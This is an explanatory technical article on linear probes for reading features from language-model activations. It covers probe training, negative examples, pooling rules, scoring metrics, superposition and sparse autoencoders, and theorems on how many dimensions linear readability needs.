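# Testing whether features are linearly readable from a model's activations

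## How a linear probe is built and scored

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information is available at a given point in the network, such as whether the text is in French or whether a name in it belongs to a politician. If a probe predicts the property correctly on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is linearly readable at that point, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. Papers also call such properties linearly decodable or linearly accessible. It takes other experiments to determine whether the network uses the information.

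### What a probe reads

Most current probing work studies language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information between tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. In models that generate text, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later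 ones, so a token's vector can't reflect the words after it.

Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream, and later layers read from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give equations for layer $\ell$ that, leaving out some rescaling steps, amount to

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + W_2\, g(W_1 h'_\ell + b_1) + b_2$$

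Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the $W$s and $b$s are weights the model learned in training. The function $g$ acts on each number separately, for example by turning every negative number into zero. The outputs of $g$ are the layer's neurons.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, and $d$ is its length. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which many probing papers use, $d$ is 4,096. Researchers probe both residual-stream activations and neurons, and the choice matters for probes that use only a few coordinates. Since $g$ treats every neuron separately, a single neuron may mean something by itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons as a privileged basis for this reason. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights to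 match, and get the same computation. There is therefore little reason to expect any one of its coordinates to line up with a property that people would recognize.

Here, a feature is whatever property of the input a researcher trains a probe to predict. This follows Gurnee and colleagues, who use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognize. Barez and colleagues instead use it for a structure in the activations that also affects the model's behaviour.

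### From neuroscience to network layers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) traces probing to computational neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what information biological neurons represent. From about 2015, language researchers trained classifiers on the internal vectors of artificial neural networks to test whether the classifiers could recover syntactic categories or sentence length. The name "probe" and much of current practice come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers.

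Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, at every layer to predict the image's class, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of the sixteen blocks they probed, with only one tiny reversal. Part of that drop may come from the larger number of values available to each probe, which rose from 256 at the first block to 2,048 at the last. But error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 values each.

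The result looks odd at first because a layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the image than that layer does. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. A linear probe similarly measures how easily a very simple model can extract a property, so the score can be low even when the information is present in a more tangled form.

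On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probes on an untrained network with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not by itself show that the network learned the feature, and later work added controls for this.

### One probe, step by step

To build a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician, for example, a researcher starts with politicians' names labelled 1 and other texts labelled 0. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose procedure is typical, assembled 113 such two-class datasets, on topics ranging from an athlete's sport to whether a headline made the front page.

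The next step is to run the model on every text and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token of each text and compared layers. Layer 20 worked best in Gemma-2-9B, and layer 16, about halfway up, worked best in Llama-3.1-8B by a slim margin. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained.

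The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe checks how far an activation lies along it. To find $w$ and $b$, a program minimizes the following loss over $n$ training examples, where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$:

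$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which penalizes the probe for confidence in the wrong answer. If an example's label is 1, it adds about 0.1 to the sum when the probe gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Minimizing the cross-entropy is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio noted, so the program cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. If a feature has more than two values, such as which of ten languages a text is in, the probe has one weight vector per value. For a numerical feature such as latitude, the probe uses linear regression instead of logistic regression.

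The last term of the loss is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It is there because a probe usually has more weights than it needs. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 examples, while a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. With so many, some choice of $w$ will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin toss. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe which overfits in this way yields a meaningless measurement. (Control tasks, which use random labels on purpose, measure how much a probe can memorize.)

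Researchers don't know the right penalty in advance, so they try several and compare them on validation data, which are examples left out of the fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude. With more than 128 labelled examples, they set aside a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, in which each sixth of the data serves once as the validation set while the probe trains on the rest. They then scored the chosen probe on a test set they had not used for fitting or tuning. Their test sets had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average. The separate test set matters because the best of ten validation scores is partly due to luck, which inflates that score but not the test score.

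Logistic regression is not the only way to get $w$. A researcher can simply subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and use the difference as the direction. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared the two on 17 features in three models. The scores were almost the same: an average AUC of 0.737 for the difference of averages and 0.731 for logistic regression. (AUC, defined below, is a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

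### The negative examples decide what a probe tests

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the feature the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, hardly any of them concern people, so a probe that detects people in general will score well. Using the names of people who are not politicians as negatives removes that shortcut, but the probe may still detect anything political, including phrases such as "The Democratic Party". Ruling out both shortcuts requires both kinds of negatives, and there may be other correlated features that nobody has thought of.

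*PoolBench* shows how much the choice of negative texts can affect a probe's score. For its "bureaucratic" feature, the positive texts are summaries of US legislation and the negatives are Yelp reviews. Probes reached an average AUC of about 0.94, but a probe could achieve that by distinguishing legislation from restaurant reviews. For "causation", Agarwal used passages with words like "because" as positives and removed the causal connectives from the same passages to make the negatives, which kept the topic and most of the vocabulary the same. Probes for this feature had an average AUC of 0.39.

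Agarwal attributes this second score to the models not representing causation in a usable form at the chosen layer. That may be right, but if the feature were merely absent, the probe should score about 0.5, the same as guessing, and 0.39 is clearly worse. The pairing could be responsible. If cross-validation puts one version of a passage in the training data and the nearly identical version with the opposite label in the validation data, a probe that has fitted the first will tend to get the second wrong. Matched pairs are a good way to remove shortcuts, but both versions should be on the same side of the split.

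Exact copies of a passage in both the training and test sets inflate a probe's score. Agarwal removed 87 such passages.

In one dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could score well using only that small shortcut. A quick way to check for such shortcuts is to see how well a classifier does from word counts alone. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the first attempts relied on words that revealed the label. They changed how they generated the data, then used a word-count classifier to find and discard examples that could be classified by words like "minor" or "trivial".

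When a probe will be used in practice, the most useful negative examples are those it is likely to mistake for positives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests look much like requests from people defending their own systems, so the training data included defenders' requests as "hard negatives", along with ordinary traffic.

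The choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of texts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels instead marked each piece as the current player's or the opponent's. Someone who had tried only the first labelling might have concluded that the board state was not linearly readable from the model's activations.

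### Reading one token or many

A text has as many activations as it has tokens, and a probe for a feature of the whole text must turn them into one score. Researchers call this pooling. For a text of $T$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the common rules are these:

| Rule | Score | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $w \cdot x_T + b$ | Depends on what the final token happens to be |
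| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w \cdot x_t + b$ | Dilutes a signal that only a few tokens have |
| Maximum | $\max_t\,(w \cdot x_t) + b$ | One stray token can decide the score |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t) + b$ | More to fit, and no longer strictly linear |

The last token is a natural choice because only its activation can draw on the entire text. For the mean, averaging the activations and then applying the probe gives the same result as applying the probe to each token and averaging the scores. The order does matter for the maximum. Kantamneni and colleagues report that taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens and probing the resulting vector works poorly in the residual stream. This is expected where single coordinates have no special meaning. The version in the table takes the maximum of the scores.

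Attention pooling replaces the fixed rule with one that the probe acquires in training. It has two weight vectors, $q$ and $v$. The first decides how much each token counts:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot x_u)}$$

The weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, the rule reduces to the mean over tokens; if $q$ is large, almost all the weight can fall on a single token. The second vector, $v$, has the same role as $w$ in an ordinary probe. Because the weights depend on the activations, the total is no longer a weighted sum with fixed weights. A good score therefore supports a slightly weaker claim, that the feature is linearly readable at tokens that another linear score can pick out. The fitting problem is also no longer convex, so different random starts can give different probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large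 Language Models* (2026) trains three probes and averages their scores.

No pooling rule is best in every case. In the *PoolBench* comparison, the mean averaged an AUC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. These differences are small compared with the differences between features. The first token scored 0.502, about what guessing would give, because none of the passage comes before it. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes conversations on synthetic examples and tested them on real ones. Attention did best overall, with the mean close behind, and the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of company reporting topics, the last token was best for environmental content and the maximum was best for social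 and governance content.

Averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a few relevant tokens, since ten tokens out of 10,000 make up only a thousandth of the mean. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Attention pooling instead raised too many false alarms on long texts. To address this, they used the single highest-scoring token rather than the weighted average.

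The pooling rule should also be the same in training and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token, and kept the maximum score. This performed worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC for truthfulness. The result is only weak evidence against using the maximum, because the directions were fitted only at the last token.

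Mean pooling causes a subtler problem with contrast pairs, in which the same statement appears once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe reads the difference between the two activations. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations before the final word are identical in both versions and cancel out. Mean pooling therefore leaves the difference at the last token divided by the length of the text, which makes length part of the measurement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 true and false statements. One kind of probe classified 66% of the statements as true with the division and 55% without it.

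When a feature belongs to a stretch of text, pooling the activations loses some detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a probe on averaged activations identifies French, the signal may still come from something narrower, such as French nouns.

### Scoring

A probe's output is a number, and turning it into a yes or a no takes a threshold. Each test example then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

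$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the probe's predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it labels positive. The F1 score combines precision and recall as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which is low whenever either of them is low. The false-positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, is the share of actual negatives that the probe labels positive.

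Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to work out what a probe's neurons respond to, as well as to score the probe. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns when the researcher was looking for French in general.

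AUC does without a threshold. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example $x^+$ a higher score than a random negative example $x^-$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big)$$

A probe that guesses at random gets an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1. AUC is convenient for comparing probes across datasets because it has this fixed scale and doesn't depend on the proportion of positives. But because it ignores that proportion, it can be a misleading measure of how well a probe would work on ordinary text, where most features are rare.

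Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a balanced test set nearly every alarm is real. If only one token in 1,000 has the feature, more than nine alarms in ten are false:

| | Balanced: 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives | Rare: 1,000 positives, 999,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 950 | 950 |
| False positives | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
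| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

Both columns describe the same probe with the same AUC, and only the share of positives differs. Accuracy is higher in the second column, where positives are rare, but a classifier that always answered no would do better still, at 99.9%. Many probing datasets are balanced by design, so a precision of 99% reported in a paper may not hold on running text. The second column is the relevant one for a claim that a neuron responds only to French.

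A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed for rare features. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUC above 0.95 on the datasets they used for development, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when the threshold was set to allow a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they tried as a classifier caught 55%, using far more compute.

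### Superposition, sparse probes and sparse autoencoders

The probe described so far is dense, meaning it may use all $d$ coordinates. Its success shows that a feature is readable somewhere in the activation, but not whether the information is in one neuron or in thousands. Gurnee and colleagues compare these possibilities to theories about the brain. At one extreme, a single cell responds to one thing, as in the well-known report of a neuron that fired at pictures of Jennifer Aniston. At the other, only the activity of a whole region is informative.

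A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights. With $k = 1$, it tests whether a single neuron is enough to read the feature. If a probe that uses only a few neurons does about as well as a dense probe, which can use all of them, the readable information is concentrated in a few neurons. Finding the best few among thousands is a hard search problem.

One reason a feature might not have its own neuron is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. At most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, so additional features need directions that overlap. In a plane, three directions can sit 120 degrees apart, but activating one then produces a weaker, negative reading along the other two. This interference may be tolerable if few features are active at once. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons,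 which respond to several unrelated features, unlike monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

Superposition usually comes with the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. This is a stronger claim than linear readability, because a probe can succeed on one feature whatever the rest of the activation looks like. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only after one specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

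Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover such directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of numbers called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from them as a sum of learned directions. The standard training loss is $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term favors accurate rebuilding, and the second favors using few directions at a time. If the method works as intended, a latent corresponds to one recognizable feature more often than a neuron does, so a sparse probe on latents should need very few of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with between about 16,000 and one million latents, and each of their probes used 16 or 128 of these.

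## What mathematics says about reading features linearly

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labelled examples whether or not the activations contain the feature. An exact formula gives the number of labellings such a probe can fit, and it shows why only held-out scores count as evidence. Recent theorems concern how many dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to read every feature stored in it.

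### How many labellings a linear classifier can fit

Take $n$ activations of length $d$ and give each a label of yes or no. There are $2^n$ ways to do this. A linear classifier can reproduce a labelling if some flat boundary, called a hyperplane, has all the yeses on one side and all the noes on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted these labellings. Researchers call the result Cover's theorem, after the paper he published in 1965, although he credited the proof to earlier authors, going back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. For hyperplanes that pass through the origin, the number is

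$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Each labelling that a hyperplane can produce on the first $n$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of the hyperplanes producing it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ such labellings. Therefore $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, and repeating this step gives the sum above.

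An ordinary probe also has a constant $b$, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding one coordinate that always equals 1, so $d$ becomes $d+1$. For four points in a plane, the formula then gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair.

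When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^n$, the total number of possible labellings. This is the usual situation in probing. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights can separate 1,024 examples in general position under any labelling. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the model represents the feature.

With more examples the change is sudden. For a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, the formula gives these shares:

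| Training examples | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

The halfway point is always at two examples per adjustable number, which Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

He also worked out how often a perfect fit leaves a new point ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes put it on the yes side and others on the no side. With $n$ examples, $d$ coordinates and a constant, the share of separable labellings that leave it ambiguous is $C(n,d)/C(n,d+1)$, which equals 1 whenever $n \le d$. So with 1,024 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, any new activation in general position is on the yes side of some perfect probes and the no side of others. Even with ten times as many examples as dimensions, about one separable labelling in nine leaves the new point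 ambiguous.

Trained probes nevertheless do well on new examples, and the reason lies in what Cover left out. His count treats all labellings as equally likely. It ignores any tendency of examples with the same label to cluster, and any preference of the training method for one hyperplane over another. Real features do cluster, and the penalty on large weights supplies a preference. Without the penalty, logistic regression on separable data has no best answer at all, since multiplying a separating $w$ and $b$ by a larger number always lowers the cross-entropy. If the labels really were coin tosses, the probe would get about half of any new examples right, however well it fitted the old ones. A good held-out score therefore can't come from capacity alone. (Whether the network or the probe deserves the credit is a separate dispute, which turns on control experiments.)

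General position is a strong assumption for real data. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that it usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and extend the count to such cases. Capacity then depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the number of entries in each vector. If the activations in a dataset all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace and were otherwise in general position, a probe could fit only about a quarter of the labellings of 1,024 examples. Repeated activations restrict it further, because no probe can give two identical vectors different labels. The 100% in the table is therefore an upper limit, and the amount a probe can memorize on a particular dataset has to be measured.

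### Linear representation and linear readability

Counting arguments treat activations as arbitrary points, but most theories of language models assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this assumption doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read each feature.

Suppose a layer stores $m$ features whose values on some input are $z_1, \dots, z_m$. Linear representation is the claim that the activation $f$ has the form

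$$f = Az = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j a_j$$

where $a_j$, the $j$th column of the matrix $A$, is feature $j$'s representation vector. Linear readability concerns the way back. It requires a probe vector $b_i$ for each feature such that $b_i \cdot f$ is close to $z_i$. With the probe vectors as the columns of a matrix $B$, this becomes

$$B^\top A z \approx z$$

This is a more demanding sense of "readable" than the one used for a single probe, since it applies to all $m$ features at once and asks for their values as well as a yes or no. Multiplying out one row shows what can go wrong:

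$$b_i \cdot f = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other feature that is active.

Suppose that in a two-dimensional activation space, "cat" has the representation vector $(1,0)$ and "happy" has $(1,1)$, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. A text with a cat value of 3 and a happy value of 2 has the activation $3(1,0) + 2(1,1) = (5,2)$. Reading "cat" along its own representation vector gives 5, which is too high by 2, the value of "happy". But the probe vector $(1,-1)$ gives $5 - 2 = 3$ for "cat", and $(0,1)$ gives 2 for "happy". Both readings are exact because each probe vector is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector.

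So a feature has two directions, one along which the model stores it and one along which a probe reads it, and they can differ. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular for every feature, while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. If all the vectors have length close to 1, the two directions must agree. Otherwise, a probe's weights don't necessarily show the direction along which the model stores a feature. The two ways of fitting a probe described earlier can also give different directions. If "happy" is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference of averages gives a multiple of $(1,0)$, the representation vector, whereas a regression on the cat value gives $(1,-1)$.

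That example had as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, because $B^\top A$ has rank at most $d$ and so can't equal the $m \times m$ identity matrix. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest case, two features in one dimension. One can store them linearly as $f = z_1 - z_2$, with both values zero or positive. If the features are rarely active together, replacing negative numbers with zero recovers $z_1$ from $f$ and $z_2$ from $-f$ almost every time. This readout is nonlinear; no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either feature.

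### How many dimensions linear reading needs

How much interference matters depends on how many features are active at once. For example, twelve yes-or-no features can be stored in a plane as arrows of length 1 pointing to the hours on a clock face. If only one is active at a time, a linear probe can detect any of them, because a straight line can separate the tip of one arrow from the other tips and the center. If two can be active at once, the arrows for eleven o'clock and one o'clock can add up to an arrow of length 1.73 pointing at twelve. Any linear probe that outputs yes for the twelve o'clock arrow and no when nothing is active must also wrongly output yes for this sum. A nonlinear rule could tell the two cases apart by their length.

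Garg and colleagues work out how this scales. They suppose that at most $s$ of the $m$ features are active on any input, and ask how large $d$ must be for every feature's reading to be within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of its value. The results hold up to constant factors, which in the linear case depend on $\varepsilon$:

| Decoder | Dimensions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | $s \log(m/s)$ | Enough |
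| Linear | $\dfrac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log(m/s)$ | Needed |
| Linear | $s^2 \log m$ | Enough |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a mostly-zero list of numbers from a small number of measurements. Its decoder finds the list $z'$ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy $Az' = f$. The other two rows are the new results. Linear reading still allows superposition, and the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions a linear decoder needs, while it only roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs.

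The proof that $s^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each entry of $A$ is set to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ by coin toss, and the columns also serve as the probes. Each column then has length 1, and the overlap $a_i \cdot a_j$ of two columns is an average of $d$ coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$, so it is usually small. By a standard inequality, the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs of columns, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This bound is less than 1 once $d$ is larger than $4 \ln m / \mu^2$, so there must be a matrix in which no pair exceeds $\mu$. At most $s$ features interfere with a reading, each by at most $\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/s$ keeps the total interference to at most $\varepsilon$ and gives $d$ of order $s^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

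The lower bound must hold for every choice of $A$ and $B$, including those in which representation and probe vectors differ. The proof uses the $m \times m$ matrix of products $b_i \cdot a_j$, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most $d$. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if $d$ is too small, some probe must respond to another feature by more than $\varepsilon/s$.

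One such pair does no harm, because its interference is within the allowed error. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of about $m/4s$ features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of connections in a network where every large group of nodes contains a connected pair. Here it implies that at least one probe responds to $2s$ other features, and at least $s$ of these interfere with the same sign. An input with only $s$ of those same-sign features active shifts the probe's reading by more than $\varepsilon$, even though the probe's own feature is absent, so the decoder fails.

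This last step shows how strict the requirement is, since one pair of matrices has to work for every combination of $s$ features, including combinations that no text would contain. The theorems also assume that feature values lie between $-1$ and 1 and that the activation equals $Az$ with no noise. The lower bound further requires that $\varepsilon$ isn't extremely small.

Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes-or-no features, where a linear classifier only has to separate active from inactive. They extend it to probes that add a constant and apply an increasing function such as the sigmoid, so it also covers logistic regression and the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, which computes each latent from one weighted sum.

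These bounds don't limit a probe for one particular feature, because a model could give that feature a direction perpendicular to all the others and crowd the rest together. But they do change how to interpret a failed probe, because the feature may be present in the sum with too much interference for any linear probe to read it.

### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

An average score on held-out text depends on the combinations of features that usually occur, not on the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore considers any one fixed set of $s$ active features, draws all the feature directions at random, and requires only that every reading be accurate with high probability. For this, $d$ of order $s \log m$ is enough, even with a linear decoder.

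The square disappears because interference mostly cancels. Two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, with a random sign. In the worst case all $s$ overlaps have the same sign and add up to about $s/\sqrt d$. Typically some are positive and others negative, and the total is nearer $\sqrt{s/d}$. Without noise, and with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, Vompa's condition becomes

$$d \ge \frac{2s}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

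With a million features, 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees accurate readings for any 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features, with a 1% chance of failure. Both results give sufficient conditions, so the true limits may be higher.

Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each of many settings. A slightly sharper version of the formula closely predicted the failure rate wherever failures were rare. Unlike the directions in a trained model, the simulated directions were random. In a trained model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions, so their interference adds up. This can help a probe when the two occur together, as they usually do, but it hurts on a phrase like "Christmas in July".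 A test set drawn from ordinary text would contain few such cases. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

In one experiment on a language model, Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-4B, replaced the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, and measured how much the model's loss in predicting text rose. It rose by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder, but by only 0.041 with an encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. This would be expected if a single linear reading missed features that a nonlinear procedure can find. But the loss rose by 0.132, more than with the ordinary encoder, when he used another nonlinear encoder that revises all its estimates together over 16 rounds, so the choice of procedure evidently matters at least as much as nonlinearity.

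### Testing whether activations are sums of features

All these bounds assume $f = Az$. A follow-up paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), tries to make that assumption testable. It requires only that the features be recoverable by some method, which need not be linear. More precisely, it assumes that at most $s$ features are active at once, none has a negative value, and no combination of up to $2s$ feature directions comes close to cancelling out.

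If the inputs also cover a rich enough range of feature combinations, the decomposition is essentially unique. Any other exact decomposition with the same number of features needs more than $s$ active at once for some inputs, and one with fewer features needs at least $2s$ for some inputs. This conclusion is surprisingly strong, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a reason to doubt the assumption. Different sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, which seems to contradict uniqueness.

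Their explanation is that an autoencoder with too few latents finds only the most common features, and a larger one finds those and more. If so, features from small autoencoders should reappear in all the larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. On the same comparison, the overlap was never above 15% for principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

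These results support the idea that some stable set of directions exists. They are weaker evidence that activations consist only of such directions, since about 30% of the smaller autoencoders' features didn't persist. They also don't establish whether a linear probe could read the features, because the theory permits nonlinear decoding.

### Whether the architecture favors linear reading

If reading features linearly takes many dimensions, the success of linear probes on transformers needs explaining. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture makes linear readability necessary. The parts of a transformer pass information to each other through linear maps. The unembedding, the matrix at the end of the model, turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Attention multiplies an activation by fixed matrices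 when it copies information from one token to another. They argue that a feature that passes through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context.

Their central theorem starts from a feature $y$ that one can decode linearly from the output of such a map $W$. This means that for some vector $\phi$ and function $g$,

$$\phi \cdot W h(c) = g(y(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation. The left side equals $w \cdot h(c)$ with $w = W^\top \phi$, so the direction $w$ reads the feature in every context. The algebra is correct, but the premise already contains the conclusion. A feature that is linearly decodable after a linear map is linearly decodable before it. The open question is why the features people care about should satisfy the premise, and the theorem doesn't address that.

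Attention's copying step is linear, but a linear map can carry information that can't be read linearly, so this doesn't settle whether features are linearly readable either. For example, some models store the days of the week around a circle. A linear map will generally turn the circle into an ellipse on which the days are still distinct, and a later nonlinear step can tell them apart.

Transformers have such steps. Suppose a layer stores two features with values 0 or 1, and the model needs to know whether exactly one of them is active. No linear probe on the two values can answer this, for the same reason that no line separates opposite corners of a square. Two neurons in the next feed-forward layer can, by computing

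$$\max(0,\, z_1 + z_2) - 2\max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$$

which is 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise. Attention also has a nonlinear part, in which it decides how much each token should count, and Saurez and colleagues say that features used only there may not follow their rule.

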